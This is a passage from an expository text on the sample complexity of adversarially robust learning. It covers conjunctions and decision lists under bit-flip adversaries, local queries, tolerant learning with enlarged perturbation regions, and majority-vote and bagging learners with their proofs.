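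A simple example uses two classifiers, "bit 1 is 1" and "bit 2 is 1", and a distribution in which these two bits are always equal. Both classifiers fit every sample, but they disagree once the adversary flips bit 1, so the learner's output must disagree with one of them on the flipped input. The output's robust risks against the two possible concepts therefore add up to at least 1, and at least one of these risks is 1/2 or more. This holds for any amount of data, even if the learner can give an improper output such as a majority vote.

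The same argument works for any non-trivial class. Such a class has two members that agree on one string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, at some step we go from a string z where the two members agree to a string where they disagree. If z is the only input that occurs, the learner cannot tell which of the two is the true concept.

### Smooth distributions and the log d threshold

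These distributions are extreme because they give some strings zero probability and their neighbours positive probability. Gourdeau and colleagues exclude them by requiring that flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor. The uniform distribution satisfies this condition, and so do many distributions with mild dependence between bits.

Under such distributions, the standard algorithm learns monotone conjunctions from polynomially many examples when r is of order log d. It starts with the conjunction of all d bits and, for each example labelled +1, drops every bit that is 0 in that example. It never drops a bit of the true conjunction c. The proof has two cases, which are easiest to follow for uniformly random strings.

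If c has few bits, the learner identifies it exactly. When c has l bits, each draw has probability 2^−(l+1) of being a positive example in which a given irrelevant bit is 0, so 2^(l+1) · ln(d/δ) examples are enough to remove all irrelevant bits with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner's hypothesis is then c itself, which has zero true-concept loss at any radius.

If c has many bits, the learner may never see a positive example, but the adversary can rarely exploit this. The learner's conjunction contains all the bits of c, so the two conjunctions can disagree only on strings that c labels +1. To reach one, the adversary has to turn every 0 among the l bits of c into a 1. A random string has about l/2 such zeros, so if l is well above 2r, it rarely has r or fewer.

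For r = log₂ d, we can separate the two cases at 4 log₂ d bits, provided d is large enough for the chosen ε. Identifying the shorter conjunctions then takes at most about 2d⁴ ln(d/δ) examples, which is polynomial in d. The next table gives an example with d = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, using exact binomial probabilities. These figures are not in the paper.

| Bits the adversary may flip (r) | Longest conjunction the learner must identify exactly | Examples that suffice |
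|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 bits | 970 |
| 1 | 10 bits | 16,000 |
| 2 | 13 bits | 125,000 |
| 3 | 16 bits | 1 million |
| 5 | 21 bits | 32 million |

### Two conjunctions that random examples rarely tell apart

Part of this growth comes from the algorithm, but no learner can avoid an exponential dependence on r. The 2019 paper showed that polynomially many examples are too few once r grows faster than log d, even on uniformly random strings. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks*, raised the lower bound to nearly 4^r by showing that 2^(κr) examples are too few for any κ below 2 once d and r are large enough.

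The proof uses two conjunctions, c₁ and c₂, with 2r bits each and no bits in common, so r must be at most d/4.

1. A random string satisfies each conjunction with probability 4^−r. With up to about 0.35 · 4^r examples, there is at least an even chance that both conjunctions label the whole sample −1. The learner then has no evidence about which one is the true concept.
2. A random string has at least r ones among the 2r bits of c₂ with probability above 1/2. The adversary can then flip the remaining zeros and satisfy c₂. These flips do not touch the bits of c₁, which almost certainly still gives the label −1.
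3. So for about half of all inputs or more, the adversary can reach a string on which the two conjunctions disagree. Whatever the learner outputs is wrong there about one of them.

If we choose the true concept at random from the two, the learner's expected robust risk is at least about 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8. The paper's exact constant is 5/48, or slightly over 0.1.

For d = 100, the first step allows about 363,000 examples when r = 10 and about 380 billion when r = 20. Ordinary learning needs on the order of d examples, so the lower bound exceeds that number once r is larger than about half of log₂ d. At r = log₂ d the bound is around d², which is still polynomial, but at r = (log₂ d)² it is d^(2 log₂ d), which grows faster than any polynomial in d.

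A much stronger adversary can defeat any classifier that is not almost perfect. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) that, on uniformly random strings, an adversary who flips on the order of √d bits can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, a little over 100 flips are enough. This result is not about sample size, but it explains why a learner facing such an adversary has to identify the concept almost exactly.

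### Decision lists, parities and halfspaces

The lower bound also holds for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as decision lists. A decision list applies a series of tests to the input and returns the label attached to the first test the input passes. The 2022 paper shows that decision lists are also learnable under smooth distributions when r = log d, if each test involves at most a fixed number of bits. The threshold for these lists is therefore of order log d too.

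The proof shows that if two lists rarely disagree, an adversary with log d flips rarely reaches a string where they disagree. An ordinary learner is therefore robust if run with a small enough target error, but that target is so small that the guarantee is polynomial only in a formal sense. For tests of two bits on uniformly random strings, the exponent of 1/ε is of order 8² · 2⁸ = 16,384. The thesis gives better bounds for some simpler lists, including those with tests of one or two bits.

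Some classes have no such threshold. A parity function labels a string by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Each example gives one linear equation for the unknown set of bits, so d + 10 uniformly random examples identify the function with probability above 99.9%. The learner is then robust at any radius. Majority functions, which return the more common value among certain bits, can also be learned exactly from on the order of d log(d/δ) uniformly random examples.

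The threshold for halfspaces on bit strings is open. It is at most of order log d, because conjunctions are halfspaces, but nobody has proved that halfspaces are robustly learnable up to that point. The thesis also leaves open whether every ordinary learner with polynomial sample complexity is robust to log d flips under the uniform distribution. No class studied so far is a counterexample.

Recent work on robust halfspaces addresses other problems. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran, 2025) also studies uniformly random bit strings, but its adversary corrupts the training data, not the test inputs. Lange and Vasilyan's 2025 algorithm handles test-time changes, but for continuous inputs.

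### Letting the learner ask about nearby strings

The sample gives too little information about the strings around it, so an obvious remedy is to let the learner ask about them. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) studied two kinds of question in *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*

In a local membership query, the learner asks for the true label of one string near a training example. For conjunctions that may also require bits to be 0, such queries do not remove the exponential dependence on r. Even on uniformly random strings, 2^r examples and 2^(r−1) queries are not enough, no matter how far from the examples the learner may query.

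The proof fixes two separate sets of 2r bits and considers, for each set, the 2^(2r) conjunctions that use all its bits. An answer of −1 rules out only one conjunction per set, so when r is large, most candidates remain after all these examples and queries. The argument needs many conjunctions on the same bits, but each set of bits has only one monotone conjunction, so it remains open whether membership queries help with monotone conjunctions.

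A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier and a training example x, and an oracle either confirms that the classifier agrees with c on every string within distance λ of x or returns one on which they differ. Whether this makes learning possible for every distribution depends on how λ compares with r.

Querying labels within distance λ of an input does not help if λ is smaller than r. Suppose the only input that occurs is the string of all zeros, and the true concept is either "the first r bits are 1" or "the first r + 1 bits are 1". Both concepts label every string within distance λ of this input as −1, so no query can distinguish them. However, the adversary can use r flips to set exactly the first r bits to 1, and the two concepts disagree on that string.

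If λ equals r, conjunctions become learnable under every distribution. The learner starts with a conjunction that requires each bit to be both 1 and 0. When it sees a string with true label +1, it removes the requirements that the string violates. Its conjunction remains at least as strict as c, so every counterexample has true label +1 and removes at least one of the 2d requirements. Once the learner's conjunction agrees with c around a training example, later removals cannot break that agreement. The learner therefore makes at most m + 2d queries on m examples.

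The number of examples is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which does not depend on r. For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound for finite classes gives about 11,300 examples, so the learner makes at most about 11,500 queries. In practice, using the oracle would amount to adversarial training in which someone correctly labels each altered input, and finding every counterexample could be difficult.

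For halfspaces on real-valued inputs under Euclidean balls, the same paper obtains a bound of order (d³ + log(1/δ))/ε examples with λ = r. The corresponding dimension under the fixed-label loss is only d + 1. The number of queries can be infinite, because the oracle can keep returning counterexamples closer and closer to the boundary. The paper avoids this by limiting the adversary's precision.

### Why bounds for every perturbation family still hold

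Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove bounds for every perturbation family, so their bounds cover Hamming balls of every radius. These bounds are consistent with a requirement of nearly 4^r examples because they are for the fixed-label loss, while the requirement is for the true-concept loss. Under the fixed-label loss, a training example (x, y) gives the correct label for every point in U(x), so the learner can add every perturbed copy of x to its training data with the label y. Under the true-concept loss, the learner does not know how to label the copies.

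The two conjunctions from the lower bound show how the fixed-label and true-concept losses differ. With d = 100 and r = 5, a learner that sees only examples labelled −1 can return the conjunction of all 100 bits. Its fixed-label risk is about 0.001 whichever of the two is the true concept, because random strings rarely have the label +1 and are almost never within five flips of all ones. Under the true-concept loss, the same output has a robust risk of more than 1/2, because the adversary can usually satisfy the true conjunction with at most five flips.

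Parity functions are an extreme case under the fixed-label loss. On uniformly random strings, a single flip can always change the true label, and the best parity function or constant has a robust risk of 1/2. A learner can match that risk with no data by always predicting the same label.

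## Comparing with slightly larger regions: how arbitrary regions reduce to balls

Proper learners fail on bounded linear classifiers and on the bit-string classes because they must come within ε of the best robust risk in H, measured on the same regions that the adversary uses. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, proposed a looser comparison called tolerant learning. The adversary still uses U, but the learner only has to match the best classifier for slightly larger regions.

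For balls, let R_r(h) be the robust risk of h at radius r. A tolerant learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a classifier ĥ with

R_r(ĥ) ≤ (lowest R_{r+γ}(h) in H) + ε,

where γ > 0 is the tolerance. For arbitrary regions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues define U^γ(x) as the set of all points within Euclidean distance γ of U(x). The learner's robust risk under U must then be within ε of the lowest robust risk in H under U^γ. With γ = 0, both definitions give back the original problem.

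Ashtiani and colleagues argue that the exact comparison requires too much precision. Nobody knows exactly how far a photograph can change before a person notices, so any particular radius is somewhat arbitrary. It seems pointless to require a learner to come within ε of the best risk for exactly that radius.

### How a little slack helps

A common defence trains on randomly perturbed inputs and then classifies each new input by a majority vote over random points near it. Ashtiani and colleagues analyse a version of this for balls. The learner replaces each training input with a random point from the ball of radius r + γ around it and fits an ordinary classifier h. It then smooths h by giving each point the label that h assigns to most of the ball of radius γ around it.

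Suppose the smoothed classifier mislabels some z within r of an input x. Then h mislabels at least half of the small ball around z. This small ball lies inside the ball of radius r + γ around x and makes up a fraction (γ/(r + γ))^d of its volume. So a robust error after smoothing requires h to be wrong on at least half that fraction of the larger ball, and ordinary training on random points can make such errors rare.

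The share is tiny in high dimensions, so this method needs on the order of v(1 + r/γ)^d/ε examples, provided that some member of H has zero robust risk at radius r + γ. If γ is a tenth of r, the factor (1 + r/γ)^d is 121 in the plane and about 26 billion in ten dimensions. A second algorithm, based on boosting, needs only v·d·log(1 + r/γ)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and also works in the agnostic setting. With the same γ, its factor d·log(1 + r/γ) is about 24 in ten dimensions.

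Without tolerance, the first method can fail on the real line. If the inputs −1 and 1 have opposite labels and the adversary can move each by any distance less than 1, only a threshold at exactly 0 is robust. Random training points almost never determine that threshold, and with any other threshold the adversary can cause an error on one of the two inputs.

### Robust training on enlarged regions

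Both learners are improper and assume the regions are balls. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a proper learner, tolerant RERM, for arbitrary regions. It draws an enlargement s uniformly at random between εδγ/7 and γ, then returns a member of H with the fewest robust training errors under U^s.

The guarantee requires H to be regular, meaning that for some fixed radius and every classifier in H, each point lies in a closed ball of that radius on which the classifier gives a single label. Halfspaces are regular at any radius. Classes whose decision boundaries are smooth enough are regular at some radius. Smoothness is measured by the boundary's reach, the largest distance from the boundary within which every point has a unique nearest point on it. A classifier whose boundary has reach a is regular at radius a/2. Sharp corners break the condition, because no ball inside a triangle contains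 one of its corners, and so do isolated marked points, as in the bit-string classes.

If H is regular and no region has a diameter above D, tolerant RERM needs on the order of

v·d·log(dD/(εγδ))/ε² examples.

For bounded linear classifiers, v is of order d, so the bound is of order d²·log(dD/(εγδ))/ε². The number of samples needed for proper learning, which is infinite without tolerance, is therefore finite with even a tiny tolerance.

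### The proof

The proof replaces each infinite region with a finite set of points. Let α = εδγ/7. The proof covers U^s(x) with balls of radius α/2, and the net N(x) consists of the ball centres that lie in U^s(x). The net has at most on the order of (D/α)^d points.

1. **The net lies between two regions.** A classifier that is wrong on the net is also wrong on U^s(x), which contains the net. Conversely, suppose a classifier mislabels a point z of the slightly smaller region U^(s−α)(x). By regularity, z lies in a ball of radius α/2 on which the classifier is wrong everywhere. All of this ball is within α of z, so it lies inside U^s(x). Its centre is within α/2 of some net point, and the classifier therefore mislabels that net point.
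2. **Training error on the net is reliable.** The net is a finite perturbation set, so the robust loss class for the net has VC dimension of order v times the logarithm of the number of net points, up to smaller factors. That gives v·d·log(D/α). Uniform convergence then holds for the net, although it may fail for the regions themselves.
3. **The best training error rarely jumps.** The learner minimizes errors on U^s, but step 2 controls errors on the net, so the proof must rule out a large rise in the best training error between U^(s−α) and U^s. As the enlargement grows, this error can only rise, and it never exceeds 1. Few short intervals can therefore contain a large rise. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, α is γ/1400, and the chance that the error rises by more than ε/3 just below the random s is at most about 2.1%.

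A lemma of Raman and colleagues makes the random enlargement unnecessary. They consider three losses, A ≤ B ≤ C, and assume uniform convergence only for B. A learner that minimizes the training error under C then has a risk under A at most ε above the best risk under C. Let h* be the best classifier under C. The learner's risk under A is at most its risk under B, which is at most ε/2 above its training error under B. Its training error under B is at most its training error under C, which is at most the training error of h* under C. Since h* does not depend on the sample, its training error under C estimates a single frequency, and is at most ε/2 above its risk under C.

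The lemma also applies to arbitrary regions, which goes a small step beyond both papers. Let A be the loss on U, C the loss on U^γ, and B the loss on a net made from balls of radius γ/2. If H is regular at radius γ/2, the argument in step 1 shows that B lies between A and C. So RERM on U^γ succeeds without a random draw, and the main term of the bound becomes v·d·log(D/γ)/ε², up to the logarithm of v, with no ε or δ inside the logarithm.

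For lines in the plane, regions of diameter 1 and γ = 0.01, a square grid of 145 by 145 points has a point within 0.005 of every point in an enlarged region, so the net has at most 21,025 points. By the exact Sauer–Shelah count, the robust loss class has dimension at most 58 when the loss is computed over the net, but its dimension can be infinite when the loss is computed over the original regions.

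Raman and colleagues apply the lemma but replace regularity with a joint condition on the class and the regions. The condition is that any classifier that errs on a perturbation from the smaller set also errs on a whole ball of perturbations from the larger set. They show that ℓₚ balls satisfy this condition for halfspaces.

### The dependence on dimension is sometimes necessary

A variant of the bit-string classes, which is not in these papers, shows that proper learners can't always avoid the factor d·log(D/γ). It replaces each marked point with a ball of radius γ/2, and these balls are disjoint. The classifiers are regular at radius γ/2, and the VC dimension is still at most 1. A perturbation ball of radius r has room for roughly (r/γ)^d of the small balls, so the construction with 3m centres fits as long as m is at most about d·log₂(r/γ)/2.75.

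Tolerance does not help here, because a classifier has no marks near the centres where it is robust. Some classifier therefore has zero robust risk even on the enlarged regions, and the usual averaging argument shows that m examples are not enough for any proper learner. With d = 784 and a tolerance of 2% of the radius, about 1,600 examples are too few.

### Using balls in place of points

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also give a version for classes that are not regular. Instead of the net, they use a union of small balls that covers U^(s−α)(x) and lies inside U^s(x), so the loss on this union is between the losses on these two regions, whatever the shape of the classifiers.

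The bound for unions of balls then gives a sample size of order w·d·log(dD/(εγδ))/ε², where w is now the largest adversarial VC dimension of H under fixed-radius balls, over all radii. This reduces arbitrary regions to balls, because a learner can handle regions of any shape and bounded diameter if the robust loss class has a bounded VC dimension under balls. The reduction requires the tolerance and increases the sample size by a factor of about d·log(D/γ). For halfspaces, w is d + 1, so the result is the same as before.

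### A solution or a different question?

In the circle example, where W = 1 and R = 1.02, the line for inputs 1 and 2 cuts off a thin cap inside one arc. The neighbouring arcs come within 0.0023 of the line's +1 side, and each belongs to the region of at least one other input. If we enlarge all regions by 0.0023, every line in the class is robustly wrong on at least one of inputs 3 to 6. When inputs 1 and 2 are the hidden pair, the lowest robust risk in the class therefore rises from 0 to at least 1/4.

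A larger tolerance makes the benchmark trivial. We can order the 15 arcs so that no input lacks more than four in a row. With γ = 0.32, every line is then robustly wrong on all six inputs, so the best risk is 1 and any output satisfies the tolerant guarantee.

For larger samples, a tiny tolerance has the same effect. The version that defeats a learner with 10 examples has about 30 million arcs. If the arcs are in random order, enlarging the regions by 10⁻¹⁰ almost certainly makes every classifier in the class robustly wrong on every input.

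On such distributions, enlarging the regions must raise the best risk above zero once the learner has enough data for the tolerant bound. If the best risk stayed at zero, a learner that meets the tolerant guarantee would also solve the original problem, which the theorem about proper learners rules out.

On other distributions the change is slight. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian and a halfspace with its boundary through the centre determines the labels. At radius 0.1 the halfspace has a robust risk of 8.0%, the share of inputs within 0.1 of the boundary. At radius 0.11 it is 8.8%. Someone with no strong preference between these two radii loses little by accepting the tolerant guarantee.

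Ashtiani and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper and treat the difference between the two best risks as a loss that follows from the user's indifference. The argument is convincing for balls around photographs. For the regions in the sphere construction, though, tolerant learning answers a different question. A user who needs robustness on exactly those regions learns nothing from a comparison with a benchmark risk of 1.

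The definition also needs a meaningful distance. If the adversary replaces words with synonyms, it isn't obvious what would count as a region "slightly larger" than the list of permitted sentences. Ashtiani and colleagues mention earlier work in which Montasser and others enlarge regions without a distance, by letting the adversary apply two perturbations in succession. For balls, this doubles the radius, a much larger tolerance than the ones considered here.

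### When the learner sees only random points from the regions

Tolerant RERM assumes that the learner can minimize robust error on the enlarged regions. A weaker assumption is that the learner has a sampling oracle, which returns random points from a region. This is enough for the learners in the 2023 paper, because they can rely on every region being a ball. For arbitrary regions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a learner with only a sampling oracle may need on the order of (D/γ)^d draws.

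Their proof uses two halfspaces and regions that may or may not include a small extra ball. They state the result for any learner, but the proof covers only learners that must return one of these two halfspaces. A learner that can return a third halfspace, with its boundary between the other two, does well in both cases without any draws.

A simpler construction, not in the paper, works against every learner. It has two inputs with opposite labels, each surrounded by a large ball. A small ball of radius γ lies in the gap between the large balls and belongs to the region of one of the inputs. H contains two parallel halfspaces whose boundaries pass on either side of the small ball. One of the halfspaces has zero robust risk even after the enlargement, but to choose it the learner has to know which input the small ball belongs to, and it can't learn this from labelled examples. If it guesses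 wrong, its classifier has a robust risk of at least 1/2.

A random draw reveals the answer only if it lands in the small ball. In ten dimensions, with γ equal to 1% of D, this happens with probability about 10⁻¹⁴, even if the learner is allowed to draw from the enlarged region.

### An almost proper learner for every class

For classes that are not regular, a proper learner can fail even with tolerance and ordinary balls. The class with marks converging to the centres is an example. The 2025 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues that introduced this class also shows that a small departure from proper learning is enough to avoid the failure.

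In the realizable setting, their learner runs RERM with balls of radius r + γ and then smooths the result with balls of radius γ. On the class with converging marks, smoothing erases every mark, because the marks have zero volume and so never affect a majority. This leaves the constant classifier, which is correct on all the hard distributions.

The analysis again uses a finite set between the two balls. If the smoothed classifier makes a robust error, the original classifier mislabels a substantial share of the larger ball. A set of about v(1 + r/γ)^d well-chosen points always includes one of the mislabelled points, whichever member of H the learner started from. The learner does not need to construct this set. The sample size is of order v(log v + d·log(1 + r/γ))/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

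In the agnostic setting, the learner uses a grid fine enough that every point of the space is within γ of a grid point. It runs RERM on the grid points within r + γ of each training input, then gives every point the label of its nearest grid point. If the resulting classifier mislabels some z in U(x), the grid point nearest to z has the same wrong label and is within r + γ of x, so the RERM classifier already made a robust error on the grid points around x. This learner needs about v·d·(log(1 + r/γ) + log d)/ε² examples, again up to logarithmic factors.

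Both outputs are "almost proper", since each is a single member of H with small local corrections. The 2026 majority votes depart further from H, but Montasser points out that their realizable bound requires no tolerance and does not depend on d or γ.

### Between average-case and worst-case robustness

Another relaxation changes the loss so that a classifier may mislabel a small share ρ of each region. Proper learning can still fail under this loss, but Raman and colleagues found that a slightly stricter benchmark avoids this failure.

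Suppose the learner may mislabel a share ρ of each region but only has to match the best classifier at a smaller share ρ*. Then minimizing the training error at ρ* succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. In the lemma about three losses, a gradual loss lies between the two sharp ones. It is 0 up to ρ*, then rises linearly to 1 at ρ. Minimization succeeds because uniform convergence holds for the gradual loss, although it can fail for both sharp ones.

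The number of examples is of order v/((ρ − ρ*)²ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For ρ = 10% and ρ* = 5%, the factor 1/(ρ − ρ*)² is 400. Unlike the bounds for larger regions, this one does not involve the dimension of the input space.

RERM itself has a similar guarantee. With about v/(ρ²ε²) examples, the share of inputs on which its output mislabels more than a fraction ρ of the region is at most ε above the best worst-case robust risk in H. The weighting of perturbations used to measure the mislabeled fraction of the region must be fixed in advance, but RERM does not need it as input. So RERM does well against an adversary who tries a few random points, even for the bit-string classes, where it can fail completely against one who searches the whole ball.

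This protection is weak in high dimensions. Suppose the boundary of a halfspace lies at distance r/12 from an input. In 784 dimensions, the halfspace then mislabels only about 1% of the ball of radius r around the input, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to any hyperplane through its centre. The classifier would pass a test with ρ slightly above 1%, but an adversary could cause an error by moving the input straight towards the boundary for about a twelfth of the permitted distance.

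## Majority votes: one data requirement for every perturbation family

Every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable under every perturbation family if the learner may output a majority vote over members of H, as Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019. In the realizable setting their learner needs on the order of

(v·v*·log(v·v*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε

examples, whatever the perturbation sets look like. In the agnostic setting the bound is v·v*/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

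The dual VC dimension v* is the size of the largest group of classifiers for which every combination of labels occurs at some input. For lines in the plane it is 2. Two crossing lines cut the plane into four regions, one for each pair of labels, but three lines form at most seven regions, too few for the eight combinations of three labels. The same kind of count gives v* = d for halfspaces in d dimensions. In general v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1, and some classes attain this. With v = 10, v* can be 2,047, which makes the product v·v* 20,470, compared with 10 for ordinary learning.

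### Boosting and compression

As with finite perturbation sets, the 2019 proof uses boosting to build a majority vote that is robustly correct on the whole training sample but depends on few of its examples.

1. **Candidates.** By ordinary learning theory there is a number n, of order v, with the following property. For any distribution on which some member of H is perfect, we can find n examples such that every member of H that fits them has error below 1/3. The candidates for the vote are the outputs of RERM on all groups of n training examples, so there are at most about mⁿ of them.
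2. **Test points.** The vote has to be right at every perturbation of every training example, and there may be infinitely many. But if all candidates agree on two perturbations with the same correct label, we need to keep only one of the two. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, with points and classifiers swapped, leaves a number of test points whose logarithm is of order v·v*·log m.
3. **Boosting.** However we weight the test points, some candidate mislabels less than a third of the weight. To find it, we take n suitable test points, trace each one back to the training example it perturbs, and run RERM on those examples. The result is right at all n points. Boosting combines such candidates into a sequence of order v·v*·log m classifiers, of which at least 5/9 are right at each test point.
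4. **Thinning.** A random selection of order v* classifiers from the sequence changes this share by less than 1/18 at every point simultaneously. Since 5/9 − 1/18 = 1/2, the majority is still right everywhere.
5. **Compression.** Each selected classifier depends on n training examples, so the vote depends on K of them, where K is of order v·v*.

The other m − K examples were not used to build the vote, so they can test it. A vote with robust risk above ε passes all of these tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−K). There are at most m^K ways to choose the K examples, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is at most (K ln m + ln(1/δ))/(m − K).

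The factor v* in the data requirement comes from the thinning step, because the proof needs about v training examples for each classifier in the vote. The method is very slow. It makes on the order of m^v calls to RERM, or about a billion for lines in the plane with 1,000 examples, and it needs time and memory of order m^(v·v*) for the boosting weights. Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on v could become linear.

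### A perturbation that fools many classifiers at once

In August 2026 Montasser answered yes for the realizable setting, with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner repeatedly resamples its training data with replacement, runs RERM on each resample, and takes the majority vote of the results. With order (v + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the vote has robust risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The perturbation family does not appear in the bound. Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs.

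Suppose first that an adversary must choose one perturbation φ(x) in U(x) for every input x before any data is drawn. The functions x ↦ h(φ(x)), for h in H, form a class of VC dimension at most v. In the realizable setting, a RERM classifier h is correct at every perturbation of its training examples, including the chosen ones, so x ↦ h(φ(x)) is an ordinary ERM classifier for this new class. Standard VC theory then implies that h rarely errs at φ(x) for a fresh x.

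A real adversary sees the classifier before choosing a perturbation, so a single RERM classifier can fail on almost every input. But to fool a majority vote of many RERM classifiers, the adversary needs one perturbation that at least half of them mislabel. The perturbation of x that fools the largest share of RERM classifiers depends on the data distribution but not on any particular sample. It is therefore a valid choice of φ(x), and ordinary theory limits how often that share is large.

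In the circle example, a vote of any three different lines is right on the whole circle, because each line errs only on its own arc. Bagging does not guarantee that the lines differ, so consider an awkward RERM that always gives up the two highest-numbered inputs missing from its training set. Suppose inputs 3, 4, 5 and 6 are equally likely, inputs 1 and 2 never occur, and the sample is 3, 4, 5, 5. The learner runs RERM on each of the 16 subsets of the sample.

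| Subset contains | Number of subsets | RERM returns the line for |
|---|---|---|
| no copy of 5 | 4 | 5 and 6 |
| 5 but not 4 | 6 | 4 and 6 |
| 4 and 5 but not 3 | 3 | 3 and 6 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 3 | 2 and 6 |

All 16 classifiers are robustly wrong at input 6, which makes up a quarter of the data. Their majority vote is robustly right at every input, including input 6, because at most 6 of the 16 classifiers vote +1 at any point of the circle. RERM on the full sample would return the line for inputs 2 and 6, which has a robust risk of 1/4.

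The vote can still fail. If the sample were 3, 4, 5, the line for inputs 5 and 6 would get 4 of 8 votes. If ties count as +1, the vote would then be robustly wrong at both inputs. A proof has to show that such failures are rare for every class and every perturbation family.

### The leave-one-out bound

In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri published a short proof, independent of Montasser's. Their learner votes over subsets of the sample, as in the example. Each subset includes any given training example with probability 1/2, which they call binomial bagging. The exact form of the learner runs RERM on all 2^m subsets.

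Suppose some member of H has no robust errors on m labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m). For each i, we form the vote from the 2^(m−1) subsets of the other examples and test it on example i. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that the vote makes a robust error in at most 60v of these m tests, however large m is.

For each of these q examples, we fix a perturbation zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote without example i mislabels. We write h_A for the classifier that RERM returns on the subset A.

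**Many subsets give classifiers that mislabel many of these points.** The majority vote over the 2^(m−1) subsets that omit example i is wrong at zᵢ, so at least half of those subsets give classifiers that mislabel zᵢ. That is at least a quarter of all 2^m subsets. Since this holds for each of the q points, h_A mislabels at least q/4 of them on average over all subsets A.

Let g be the share of subsets whose classifier mislabels at least q/5 of the points. Those classifiers mislabel at most q points each and the others fewer than q/5, so the average is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5. The average must also be at least q/4, so g ≥ 1/16. So at least 2^m/16 subsets produce classifiers with q/5 or more errors.

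**Few subsets can share the same errors.** The points z₁, …, z_q are now fixed, and H has VC dimension v. If q is at least v, the Sauer–Shelah lemma says that members of H produce at most (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors on these points. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

2^m / (16·(eq/v)^v)

subsets. But if a subset contains example i, its classifier is robustly right there and labels zᵢ correctly. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit all the examples where the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 of those, so at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets qualify.

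**Comparing the two counts.** Together they give

2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/v)^v.

Let r = q/v. Taking the v-th root gives 2^(r/5) ≤ 16er. At r = 60 the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610, and the left side grows faster after that. So r is less than 60, which proves the bound. For lines in the plane, using the exact Sauer–Shelah count lowers the limit from 180 to 108.

This calculation does not depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets. It uses one perturbation per error, and that perturbation is the same for all 2^m classifiers, so the ordinary VC dimension limits the patterns those classifiers can produce.

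### From left-out examples to new ones

If we draw m + 1 examples, leave one out at random and train on the other m, the left-out example is equivalent to a new one. The expected robust risk after training on m examples is therefore the expected share of leave-one-out robust errors, which is at most 60v/(m + 1). So training on 60v/ε examples brings the expected robust risk below ε.

A bound on the average implies a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, but the second bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ. To replace this factor with an added log(1/δ) term, Hanneke and Shaeiri use a technique from ordinary learning. They form a vote from the first t examples for every t between m/4 and m − 1, show that the average robust risk of these votes is small with high probability, and take a majority vote over them. If the final vote errs at some perturbation, at least half of the individual votes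 err at the same perturbation, so the final robust risk is at most twice their average.

The result is the ordinary realizable rate, (v + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor, but the constant in the proof is not small. For lines in the plane and ε = 0.01, the leave-one-out bound requires about 10,800 examples to guarantee an expected robust risk below ε, whereas v/ε is 300. The theorem rules out a growing gap between ordinary and robust learning, but a practitioner could not use it to determine the required sample size.

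### When no classifier is perfect

Montasser's agnostic bound has an extra factor of about log² m. It comes from a reduction that Montasser and colleagues had used in 2019. The learner discards as few examples as possible to make the rest robustly realizable, then boosts a weak robust learner on what remains. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid the factor and obtain the ordinary agnostic rate, (v + log(1/δ))/ε².

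Their proof again compares subsets that contain an example with subsets that omit it. Let r now be the smallest number of robust errors that any member of H makes on the m training examples. For each example i, consider the classifiers trained without it. Let zᵢ be the perturbation of example i that the most of these classifiers mislabel, and let pᵢ be the share that mislabel it.

We choose a subset by flipping a coin for each example. On the chosen examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full sample, which makes r/2 on average. On the omitted examples, the expected number of errors at the points zᵢ is half the sum of the pᵢ. The difference between these two error counts depends on how well a pattern of errors can match the coin flips. Since H has VC dimension v, the best match is on average of order √(vm). The sum of the pᵢ is therefore at most r plus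 a term of order √(vm). Dividing by m, the average pᵢ is at most the best training error plus a term of order √(v/m). To make that term smaller than ε, we need m of order v/ε².

A plain majority vote is wrong whenever pᵢ reaches 1/2. The number of examples where this happens can be twice the sum of the pᵢ, so if the best classifier in H has a robust risk of 10%, the vote might have 20%. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore also learn what share of the votes an input should need for the label +1.

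To see why a good threshold exists, suppose we choose it uniformly at random between 0 and 1. On an example whose worst perturbation causes a share pᵢ of the classifiers to err, the probability of a robust error is pᵢ. The expected robust error rate is therefore the average of the pᵢ, and some threshold does at least as well. The learner builds the votes from about two thirds of its sample and uses the last third to choose the threshold. Choosing the threshold takes little data because thresholds on a single number have VC dimension 1.

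The full theorem is sharper when the best robust risk in H, which we can call R*, is small. The learner's excess over R* is at most of order

√(R*·(v + log(1/δ))/m) + (v + log(1/δ))/m.

The number of examples needed to get within ε of R* grows as R*/ε² + 1/ε. When few errors are unavoidable, so that R* is small, the learner needs fewer examples than the agnostic rate of 1/ε² would require. For example, if R* and ε are both 1%, the sum is 200, compared with 10,000 for 1/ε².

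### The number of RERM calls

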